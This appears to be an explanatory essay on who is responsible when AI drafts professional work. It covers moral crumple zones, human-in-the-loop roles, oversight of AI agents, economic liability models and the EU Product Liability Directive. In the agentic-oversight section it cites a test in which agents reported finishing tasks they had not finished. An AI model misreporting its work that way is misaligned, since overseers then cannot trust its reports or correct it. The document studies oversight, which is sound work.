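*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so it would have behaved differently if either had been different. One example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drafting assistant that proposes the usual dose regardless of the patient's kidney results fails in the same way.

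*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' problem, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case has both kinds of understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Matthias that there is a responsibility gap, but they think better design and training can prevent it.

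A person can have control in this sense without approving each action. Being present is not enough, because someone whose job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" has too little information to be in control. Control also does not guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot operate within the laws of war has meaningful control over it, which is why she is culpable.

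### A doctor with 300 notes to sign

Suppose a doctor signs 300 AI-drafted notes a day and her schedule allows two hours for it. She has 24 seconds for each note.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the operators and their screens as part of the system, so tracking depends on whether the doctor and the assistant together would produce a different note for a different patient. They probably would for ordinary patients but not for unusual ones. If the assistant leaves out a new allergy, for example, the doctor has 24 seconds to notice the omission, and nothing on the page alerts her to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they don't say what it should be for medical notes.

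It is also unclear whose reasons count. If the hospital's managers mainly want finished notes, the arrangement responds very well to that wish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say it must respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, which clearly include patient safety. But they concede that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, so a hospital could claim to meet the condition by choosing reasons the arrangement already responds to.

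On tracing, knowledge is divided between the doctor and the product builder's engineers, just as it is between the commanders and the programmers. The doctor knows that her name is on the note and that others will hold her accountable for it, but she does not know how often the assistant omits an allergy. The engineers may know this from testing, but they assume that she reads every draft.

However, the condition requires only that someone be in a *position* to understand, and the manager who set the schedule meets it. He can calculate that two hours for 300 notes allows 24 seconds each, and he can ask the builder for the system's error rates. Tracing therefore leads to him rather than to the doctor, which seems right. She may still bear some responsibility, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to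 do. Their example is a pilot, who should inspect his working environment before he is locked into it. If the doctor realised in her first week that she could not read the notes properly and told nobody, she neglected that duty. Designers must also make such checks reasonably easy.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people may blame the doctor anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

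At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had misleading instruments and no direct reading of the water level. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error.

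Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the crew. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. He and another of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that this left the pilot as the only part of the system that could officially have failed. If the instructions for a note-drafting assistant require a doctor to check every draft, its builder could likewise argue that only the doctor failed.

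The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that the technicians could not tell the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the fault. A doctor who signs a faulty AI-written note is in a weaker position than those technicians, because the error is visible in the text she signed.

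Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her work cannot show how often moral crumple zones occur. She also writes about public perceptions in the United States rather than legal liability. The operators in her cases made real mistakes too. The doctor in the cefepime case could easily have checked the dose, so she is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. The doctor who had 24 seconds per note is much closer to one.

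Grote, Parker and Crowston, in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same mismatch as a management problem. They argue that control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do it, so an organisation needs to give the same people both. Otherwise, some people may have control without accountability, and they can pass accountability on to others who lack control. Grote and colleagues also cite earlier findings that accountability reduces biases in decisions only if people understand those biases. Threatening the doctor with discipline may therefore do little good unless she knows what the assistant tends to leave out.

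### What the human is there to do

Lawmakers often respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person to the process, or putting a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it expect to combine the strengths of both and can easily end up with the weaknesses of both. Crootof and colleagues advise them to decide first what the person is for, and distinguish nine roles:

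- *corrective*: to catch errors and bias, and to fit general advice to the case
- *resilience*: to take over or shut the system down in an emergency
- *justificatory*: to give reasons that make a decision more acceptable
- *dignitary*: to protect the dignity of the person whom the decision affects
- *accountability*: to be someone who can bear liability or censure
- *stand-in*: to show that a human took part
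- *friction*: to slow the process down
- *warm body*: to preserve a human job
- *interface*: to help people deal with the system

One person can have several of these roles but be able to perform only some of them. At 24 seconds a note, the doctor can correct very little, and if she slows down she will not finish. But her signature still serves for accountability and as a stand-in. A regulator who requires a doctor's signature to make notes more accurate may therefore get little more than a person to blame.

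Crootof and colleagues give several reasons why people in the loop are often ineffective. Some approve everything, and some lose skills they no longer practise. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to monitor a machine that is used because it outperforms them. Crootof and colleagues point out that the law already affects whether a human stays in the loop, often for the worse.

They want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system, and the Boeing 737 Max shows why. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators found a flaw in the automated flight-control system and concluded that Boeing had misled the American regulator about it, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information. Requiring a pilot in the cockpit would not have fixed these problems. For the medical notes, a similar approach might limit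 how many drafts a doctor can approve in an hour, or require the assistant to highlight what has changed since the last visit.

### Less credit, the same blame

If 299 of a doctor's AI-written notes are fine and one harms a patient, she may get little credit for the 299 and full blame for the other. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, think this follows from traditional ideas about responsibility. People can deserve blame for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they didn't intend it and made little effort, but to deserve credit they have to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. A language model does much of the work, but the user still has a duty to be careful. A student deserves little praise for an exam paper that ChatGPT wrote, but she can deserve blame if she publishes its false claims and they hurt someone.

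Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps" at work. Professionals whose job becomes supervising a model will help produce good results that they cannot claim as their own achievements.

This short philosophical comment has no data on how people actually give credit and little on the skill involved in checking. A doctor who spots a missing allergy deserves credit even if she wrote none of the note, though others seldom notice a mistake she prevented. The asymmetry is also older than AI, since a senior doctor who signs a junior's letter is in much the same position.

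Porsdam Mann and colleagues want publishers to require authors to say how they used a language model, partly so that readers can judge how much credit to give them. They disclosed their own use of ChatGPT for brainstorming. But if disclosure lowers a professional's credit and leaves her blame unchanged, she has a reason not to disclose. An investigator would then find it harder to trace an error to its source.

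The asymmetry alone does not make blame unfair, because it rests on the assumption that the user was careless. Whether a doctor who read for 24 seconds was careless depends on whether the doctor could have taken longer.

### Oversight of drafts and of AI agents

The more recent *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, judged by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The overseer needs enough understanding to see when to act and enough power to do it. If she is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means, the organisation has only an illusion of control. A hospital could satisfy the tracing condition by finding one suitably informed manager, but under this definition it would also have to find out whether its doctors catch errors.

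Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. At the real-time layer, the doctor corrects a draft before signing it. At the systemic layer, someone reviews results across many patients, finds that the assistant often omits allergies, and has the builder change it. At the compliance layer, an officer enforces regulations and contracts, and can order retraining. Checking the 300 notes looks more manageable under this scheme because the hospital does not rely on one tired reader. But the hospital has to assign the other two jobs to named people and give them time to do them.

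An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal, so there may be no single draft for a person to check. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and two co-authors imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. Someone reviewing the refusals one by one would see nothing wrong, and requiring a person to approve each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

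One proposed solution is for the person in charge to specify, before the agent starts, its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she examines the pattern of what it did and revises these terms. For example, a hospital agent that renews prescriptions overnight might be allowed to renew long-standing drugs, told to take kidney function into account, and required to page a doctor if the latest results are missing. Tracking then covers a person's longer-term commitments as well as her reasons for each action.

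It is harder to say who is answerable when the terms were reasonable, the reviews were careful and the AI agent still hurt someone. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say nobody is, because an unforeseeable harm doesn't show a fault in the person's judgment that she could correct. Baum and his co-authors disagree because, although she had no opportunity to prevent the harm when it happened, her role gave her an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of its kind. They think this is enough to make her answerable to the people affected, whether or not she was at fault, but that she is not to blame if she can justify or excuse what she did.

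This strengthens the coin-toss reply to Matthias, which did not explain what a careful deployer owes after bad luck. If the person in charge set poor terms or skipped the reviews, she is at fault in the ordinary way. If her terms were sound and the system did not follow them, its provider has to answer for the harm. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, much as in Floridi's proposal to start by holding everyone fully responsible. There may still be nobody to blame, so Matthias could object that Baum and his co-authors have changed the subject. But where nobody was at fault, an explanation without blame is probably the fair result.

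*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* acknowledges that written terms and regular reviews can become oversight in appearance only. It cites a test of working agents that found eleven types of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. If people cannot oversee a high-risk agent properly, Baum and his co-authors would delay its use. Their account of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it can apply when an institution is in charge or several people share the oversight, so it does not yet cover most hospitals, law firms and banks. It also does not settle who must compensate the victim.

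## An economic model of whether the developer or the professional should pay

Economists who study accidents mostly ask which rule would prevent future injuries at the lowest cost, and care less about who deserves blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the usual answer, which comes from Steven Shavell's 1987 work on accident law: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and if several parties can each reduce it, none should escape liability entirely.

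At least two parties can reduce the harm from generative AI, since the developer can make the system more accurate and the professional can check what it produces. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) mathematically model which of them should pay for harm in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. They conclude that making the professional pay can be better only if it gets her to check, and that it stops being better once the AI is accurate enough.

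### The surgeon's choice

The expert in the model chooses between a safe act and a risky one. She might be a lawyer deciding whether to settle or go to trial, or a surgeon deciding whether to prescribe an established drug or operate. For the surgeon, prescribing has a payoff of 0 and harms nobody. Operating gives her a benefit V, but if the patient turns out to be unsuitable, which has a prior probability of q, it also causes the patient harm H and the surgeon a loss d. This loss is mainly damage to her reputation, plus any distress at having hurt someone, and she cannot transfer it to anyone else.

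Before deciding, she can buy a recommendation from an AI system. With probability p, the system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is right half the time. The recommendation is therefore right with probability p + (1−p)/2, or (1+p)/2. For example, a system with p = 0.9 is right 95% of the time.

The surgeon can pay k to check the recommendation. If the system hallucinated, she discovers this with probability m, perhaps by finding that it relied on a study that doesn't exist, and then knows to ignore the recommendation. An earlier version of the paper, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), gives the example of a design for a bridge that is too low for ships to pass under. A check never raises a false alarm, but a clean result doesn't prove that the system was reliable, since she may have missed the problem.

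Suppose V = 1, H = 4, d = 0.5, q = 0.5, m = 0.8 and k = 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the units don't matter. Without advice, operating is worth 1 − 0.5 × 4.5 = −1.25 on average, so the surgeon prescribes the drug. She also prescribes it if the AI advises against operating. The liability rule matters when the AI recommends the operation.

### If the surgeon pays

A surgeon who is liable for the patient's harm loses the full 4.5 if the operation goes wrong. Following a favourable recommendation without checking is worth 2.25p − 1.25 to her, and checking it first is worth 1.25p − 0.30.

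| p | Recommendation is right | Value of checking first | Value of not checking | Surgeon's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 55% | −0.175 | −1.025 | prescribe the drug |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.325 | −0.125 | check |
| 0.90 | 95% | 0.825 | 0.775 | check |
| 0.98 | 99% | 0.925 | 0.955 | operate without checking |

She stops checking the AI's recommendations once p reaches 0.95. With these numbers, a favourable recommendation has a 1−p chance of being a hallucination. Acting on a hallucination loses 1.25 on average, the same as operating with no advice. A check catches 80% of hallucinations, so its expected saving is 0.8 × 1.25 × (1−p) = 1−p, which exceeds its cost of 0.05 until p reaches 0.95. Below p = 0.24, the expected payoff from checking, 1.25p − 0.30, is negative, so she does not operate even if the AI recommends it.

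The argument for making the professional pay is that the surgeon then bears every cost of her decision, so the choices that are best for her are also best for her and the patient taken together.

This depends on the check catching enough errors for its cost. With these payoffs, the share of errors caught (m) has to be at least 1.8 times the cost of checking (k), or checking is not worthwhile at any level of accuracy. A doctor with 24 seconds for each AI-drafted note might catch very few errors. If she caught only 8% of them at the same cost of 0.05, she would never check, however much she was liable for. Liability would make her warier of using the tool without improving her oversight of it.

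### If the developer pays

Under developer liability, the developer pays for harm to the patient if the surgeon followed its system's recommendation. The surgeon risks only her reputation, an expected loss of at most 0.25 against a gain of 1 from operating. Even if she discovered a hallucination, operating would still be worth 0.75 to her. A check would not change her decision, so she skips it and operates on every favourable recommendation. At p = 0.8, checking would have made the surgeon and patient together better off by 0.15.

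A stronger concern for reputation would change this. If d were 2.5, she would check when p was between about 0.10 and 0.75, even though the developer paid. The threat of losing her licence could presumably have the same effect. But she would sometimes check and operate when the drug was the better choice, because the developer would still pay for the patient's harm. This is why De Chiara and colleagues find that developer liability can lead to too much checking as well as too little.

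The argument for developer liability is that it gives developers a reason to invest in accuracy. In the model, buyers know the technology's baseline accuracy but cannot see whether a particular developer has improved on it, so the price depends on what they expect. A developer who is not liable spends nothing on accuracy because an improvement that buyers cannot see would not raise the price, and buyers correctly expect this. Making the surgeon liable therefore leads the surgeon to use the system carefully but gives the developer no reason to improve it.

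A liable developer saves money by avoiding harm. If the surgeon does not check, harm occurs when the patient is unsuitable, the system hallucinates and the coin toss favours operating. The developer's expected bill is therefore q × (1−p)/2 × H, and the marginal benefit of accuracy is qH/2. In this example the marginal benefit is 1, so raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the expected bill from 0.20 to 0.10. The developer keeps investing in accuracy until a further improvement would cost more than it saves.

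If the surgeon checks, she catches most hallucinations before they hurt anyone, and the marginal benefit falls to (1−m)qH/2, or 0.2. So human checking and developer investment are partly substitutes, and a profession that got better at catching errors could end up with less accurate tools. De Chiara and colleagues show that accuracy can fall too far as a result, because the developer ignores how much the expert would benefit from a better system.

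The model probably exaggerates a real problem. Its prediction of no investment at all is too extreme for real companies, which want repeat customers and know that outsiders test their systems. But hospitals seldom learn from those tests how often a particular product gets doses wrong, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that full information about developers' risk management is not public.

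The two parties could also share liability. If each paid half, the surgeon would check when p is between about 0.10 and 0.75, and the developer's marginal benefit from accuracy would be half what it is under full developer liability. Sharing keeps both incentives but weakens them. The best split depends on whether the surgeon's checking or the developer's investment would prevent more harm, which a court would find hard to work out.

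### Liability that passes only after a check

De Chiara and colleagues also analyse a conditional rule. The surgeon is liable unless she checked the recommendation, in which case the developer is liable. The rule is supposed to give her a reason to check and the developer a reason to invest.

How well the rule works depends on what a court can see. Suppose first that it can see both whether the doctor checked and what she found. She then cannot discover a hallucination, operate anyway and make the developer pay. With the same numbers, she checks up to about p = 0.96, which is slightly wasteful because checking stops being worth its cost at 0.95. The developer has some incentive to invest, but only the weaker one of 0.2, because she catches most of its errors.

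If the court can see only that the doctor performed a check, she pays 0.05 to remove an expected liability that is usually much larger. When the check reveals a hallucination, she operates anyway, because operating is still worth 0.75 to her. She keeps checking until p reaches 0.975, but none of these checks protects a patient. Hospital software might easily create this situation, because a log can show that a doctor opened the kidney results before signing a cefepime order, but not that she compared them with the dose.

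The rule also works less well than plain developer liability once the system is accurate enough that the surgeon prefers not to check it. She then becomes liable again, and the developer has no reason to improve the system further.

If courts can at least verify that a check took place, they can apply the conditional rule. De Chiara and colleagues show that plain surgeon liability can then be strictly best only if checking is efficient, accuracy is in the middle range, reputation matters little and nobody can prove what the check found. They point out that these conditions may not be hard to meet, and that litigation over whether somebody checked properly could be very expensive.

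### How the best rule changes with accuracy

At very low accuracy the choice of rule hardly matters, because nobody should be using the system for such a decision. A liable developer can also prevent reckless use by charging more than the surgeon is willing to pay. With these numbers, it would sell to a surgeon who never checks only if it could get p above about 0.56, because below that its expected damages would exceed the most she would pay.

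In the middle range, surgeon liability preserves checking, while developer liability encourages investment. If the baseline is p = 0.50, a surgeon who pays for harm will check, and each favourable recommendation is worth 0.325. Under developer liability nobody checks, so the developer would have to raise p to 0.70 to match that value, before counting the cost of the improvement. From a baseline of 0.90, p only has to reach about 0.92. Above 0.95, the surgeon doesn't check under either rule, so surgeon liability no longer has an advantage, and developer liability still produces better systems.

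De Chiara and colleagues prove that the switch always comes before a liable expert would stop checking. A legislature that sensibly made professionals liable for an early system might therefore want to move liability to developers a few years later. The model doesn't show when to do this for any real product, because that would require knowing how much further accuracy costs and how well professionals check. The 80% detection rate in the example is a guess that experiments on real professionals could replace with a measured rate.

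Under developer liability, a small improvement in an AI system can also reduce the total benefit. An expert who cares a lot about her reputation may check a mediocre system but stop checking too early once its baseline improves a little.

In the model, developer liability is always better for less dangerous decisions. With these payoffs, if fewer than about 22% of patients were unsuitable, the surgeon would follow every favourable recommendation without checking, whoever was liable. Holding the surgeon liable would therefore not make them more careful. A lot of routine professional work may be like this, because each error is unlikely and the reader has good reason to expect the draft to be fine.

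### If buyers can see accuracy but misjudge it

The argument for developer liability depends largely on buyers being unable to observe the system's accuracy, p. De Chiara and colleagues find that if buyers could observe it, surgeon liability would give both the surgeon and the developer the right incentives. A more accurate system would reduce the surgeon's expected damages, so she would pay more for it, and the developer would invest in accuracy to charge the higher price. Reliable public testing of medical AI could therefore partly replace developer liability.

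*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) starts from this more favourable case. Its manufacturer also chooses how accurate to make an AI system and sells it to a user, whose decision may injure a third party. For example, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the user puts effort into judging whether aggressive treatment would help that patient. If the user judges the system's accuracy correctly, making the user fully liable produces the best possible accuracy and effort. De Chiara and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about investment because in their model nobody sees an improvement, so it cannot affect the price.

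Obidzinski and Oytana then consider a user who overestimates the system's accuracy. She makes too little effort even when fully liable, because she underestimates the chance of an expensive mistake. Likewise, if the true p were 0.90 but the surgeon believed it was 0.96, she would stop checking, even though a check would save 0.10 on average and cost only 0.05.

The manufacturer can exploit this mistake. It invests too much in accuracy when the user's perception of accuracy rises faster than actual accuracy, because she overpays for improvements, and too little when her perception rises more slowly. Moving some liability to the manufacturer can help, but it also gives the user less to lose, so she makes less effort. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore find that sharing liability is better only under certain conditions. These depend on how large the overestimate is and how it changes as the system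 improves, and a legislature would rarely know either.

They also consider a negligence rule that sets a minimum accuracy and makes the manufacturer liable for falling short. To set that minimum, a court would need to know what level of accuracy was worth its cost, which the manufacturer usually knows best. Courts may also struggle to measure how much the manufacturer invested. A minimum standard also does not restrain a manufacturer that overinvests because buyers overvalue each improvement.

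Obidzinski and Oytana's model is compatible with the argument from hidden accuracy. A large hospital that tests a product on its own patients is close to the informed buyer in their benchmark, so making the hospital pay could also push the developer to improve. A solo practitioner with a subscription is much closer to the surgeon who cannot see p. The best rule may therefore differ between these two buyers, even if they use the same software.

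### Who can pay and what a court can prove

De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay for any harm they cause. If the surgeon could pay only 1 of the patient's loss of 4, operating would be worth 0.25 to her even after she had found a hallucination, so she would have no reason to check for one. A harmed patient would be left 3 short. Hay and Spier (2005) suggested that the manufacturer should cover such a shortfall.

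*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) points out that AI users usually have less money than the organisations deploying the systems. It recommends joint and several liability when two or more careless parties together cause an indivisible injury, so the victim can collect the full amount from whichever can pay. It concedes that this could be expensive for small developers and deployers. Insurance would also help a victim collect, but an insured surgeon has less reason to check the AI's output unless her premium depends on whether she does.

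Some harms may be too large for any company to cover. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study products such as self-driving cars, and allow for an extreme risk that makes full liability impractical. They find that making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can improve welfare, even when it reduces investment in research, because it discourages giving the product too much autonomy. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, by contrast, damages always equal the harm.

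The conditional rule needs proof of checking, and the software's developer can influence what proof exists. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, examines AI that acts as the doctor and argues that the best rule depends on whether the medical record makes it possible to distinguish the AI's errors from the patient's own conduct and the natural course of the disease. Liability for the AI's fault works well when the record allows this, but otherwise making the developer pay also insures patients against the results of not following their treatment. Developers can shape the record as well as the recommendations. For example, a developer could log every warning that a doctor dismissed but not the data its own system failed to load. A conditional rule would then reward the developer for documenting the doctor's conduct more thoroughly than the product's failures.

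### Errors that follow a pattern

In the economic model, hallucinations are random, but errors like the cefepime overdose mainly affect one group of patients. A doctor who relied on the assistant's average p would stop checking its answers for those patients when she should continue. Hallucinations may also be biased towards one recommendation. If the surgeon's system always recommended operating when it hallucinated, more of its recommendations to operate would be false, so she should keep checking until p reached about 0.97.

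Luan, Singh and Dai model an AI system whose accuracy differs between two patient groups. As liability rises, the physician at first uses the AI less for disadvantaged patients. She uses it more for them again once liability is high enough that the firm invests in reducing the gap or switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups. Simply requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, because it distorts what the firm invests in and when the physician uses the AI.

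### More than two parties

The surgeon and the developer in the economic model represent what is usually a longer chain of people and organisations. In the cefepime case, the "developer" would include both the product builder and the developer of the AI model, and the "expert" would include both the doctor and the hospital. Making the expert pay may therefore mean making the hospital pay, which seems more sensible if the hospital decides how long each check can take. An indemnity in a contract can also move the final cost to a party the court did not choose.

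When there are many deployers, each may check too little even if its own incentives look reasonable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains that one deployer's verification of AI output produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that benefit everyone else, while that deployer bears the full cost. A hospital that finds a dosing fault and gets it fixed also protects patients in hospitals that never looked for it. Full liability for its own patients' injuries would not reward it for protecting those other patients.

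Competition between developers could also change the result. *Market for artificial intelligence in health care and compensation for medical errors* (Chopard and Musy, 2023) models two firms that sell diagnostic systems of different quality. In the model, quality does not depend on how physicians and producers divide the compensation, although the total amount affects price competition. This is probably because buyers can tell which system is better, so prices adjust to whatever division the law sets.

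*Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) presents a later model in which either of two liability rules leads producers and users to take efficient care. One combines strict liability for the producer with fault-based liability for the user, and the other makes only the physician liable. If both rules prevent harm equally well, a legislature can choose between them on other grounds, such as which one compensates injured patients sooner.

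## Liability law in the European Union, England and the United States

Legislatures and courts have to choose liability rules without knowing how accurate a given AI system is or how often professionals catch its errors. The European Union has chosen strict liability for companies that make defective software. England relies mostly on negligence. In the United States, injury claims fall mainly under state law, and judges have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Some much-discussed measures are still drafts, and one is no longer being pursued.

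| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Law, for products new to the market from 9 December 2026; many member states are late |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Dead: the European Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement | Expert opinion that does not bind courts |
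| California's AB 316 | Law since January 2026 |
| RISE Act, US Congress | Bill from June 2025, apparently stalled |
| SAFE AI Act, US Congress | Discussion draft |

### Who answers for defective software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. Manufacturers must compensate people for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. The definition of a product now includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

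In the cefepime case, the obvious defendant is the product builder. The model developer, as the maker of a component, can also be liable if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. The patient could then claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If she cannot identify any such company, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month.

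The hospital and the doctor are not normally on this list. The patient would sue them under ordinary national law, which the directive leaves in place. But a hospital that built its own assistant on a commercial model might count as a manufacturer, because the definition covers anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that substantially modified a product it had bought might also count as one. If the builder used an open-source model that was given away outside any business, the builder is liable for the model's defects, not whoever gave it away.

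Under one of the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, information is not a product, so an e-book with a wrong dose in it falls outside the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for an Austrian newspaper whose health column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. The builder's case looks weak if it argues that the cefepime dose was also information, because the assistant produced the dose for one patient by running, and the same recital describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". However, a chatbot that recites a general dosing guideline is closer to the newspaper, and courts have not yet decided which language model outputs count as information.

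A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe. The builder of a drug-ordering tool could not avoid liability by printing "always check the dose" under every order, at least if the public is entitled to expect the tool to take account of failing kidneys. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, and the recitals mention users who lose concentration, as a doctor with 24 seconds for each note might.

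Manufacturers that design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm it causes. The excuse that Matthias gave the maker of his self-adjusting lift therefore fails, at least for compensation. However, the patient cannot win merely by showing that a rival sells a better assistant.

### Losses that count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. Only individuals can claim compensation. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, so two patients with the same injury could receive very different sums in different countries. Companies cannot use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, and member states cannot cap the amount.

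The directive does not cover purely financial loss. If a lawyer relies on a precedent that an AI system invented and her client loses a lawsuit, the directive gives the client no claim against the software company. It also gives no claim to a saver who loses money after following an AI system's bad investment advice. The directive is therefore a major change for medicine but a minor one for law and finance, where victims will mostly still depend on contracts, negligence law and regulators.

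### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive gives the patient two kinds of help with this.

The first is disclosure. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the builder to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the documents. The builder may have to compile material into a form she can understand, rather than just produce existing files. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write for companies defending such claims, point out that Belgium's government has acknowledged that requiring this goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

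The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, which the builder can try to rebut. The court presumes that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A dose that looks normal but is too high for the patient is a less obvious failure, so the third presumption may not help her. If she establishes a defect, though, the court presumes that it caused her injury as long as the injury is typical of such a defect, as seizures after a cefepime overdose should be.

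In technically complex cases, the patient may still face "excessive difficulties" in proving her claim after disclosure. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if she shows that whatever she cannot fully prove is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works or why its workings make proof difficult. If nobody kept a log, there may be little to disclose, but an expert could still show through repeated tests that a defect was likely.

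### The builder's defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after it sold the product. This defence fails if the defect is in software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls, or if the defect is the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The builder of a cloud assistant can change the assistant at any time, so the builder will rarely be able to use this defence.

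The model developer has a better defence. A component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. If the builder never connected the kidney results to the model, the developer can reasonably argue that the fault was in the assistant's design. If the model received the results but its output did not take them into account, the defence is weaker, although the developer could still argue that a careful builder would never have used a general-purpose model to choose doses.

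Both companies could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. This argument seems unlikely to succeed for a well-known weakness such as hallucination.

The doctor's failure to check doesn't reduce what a liable company owes the patient. The builder could try to prove that her signature was the only cause of the injury, but if a defect and her carelessness both contributed, the builder owes the full amount. It may then seek a contribution from others under national law. Against a patient's claim, a company therefore loses one of the main advantages of putting a human in the loop. Under the rules in De Chiara and colleagues' model, one party pays, whereas here both the doctor and the builder face a claim and settle their shares in a later dispute.

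### Late national laws

The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Its original wording, "after 9 December 2026", left out the 9th itself, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". An assistant that the builder put on the market in 2025 stays under the older rules, but if a later update substantially modifies it, it counts as a new product from the date of the update. Replacing the underlying model might have this effect if it created a risk that the builder's original assessment did not foresee.

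Member states also had to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December. Lanphear and colleagues found in September 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Austria has since published a draft for consultation, but five days before the deadline its government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

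A patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite that law. The patient may therefore have to rely on the old rules for a while.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will not let companies use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties" in their draft laws, which would make the presumptions easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive permits this change and expect claimants to look for the most favourable country to sue in.

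### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and use AI. Authorities enforce it with fines, but it doesn't give injured people compensation. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and both the provider and the deployer of such a system have duties on human oversight.

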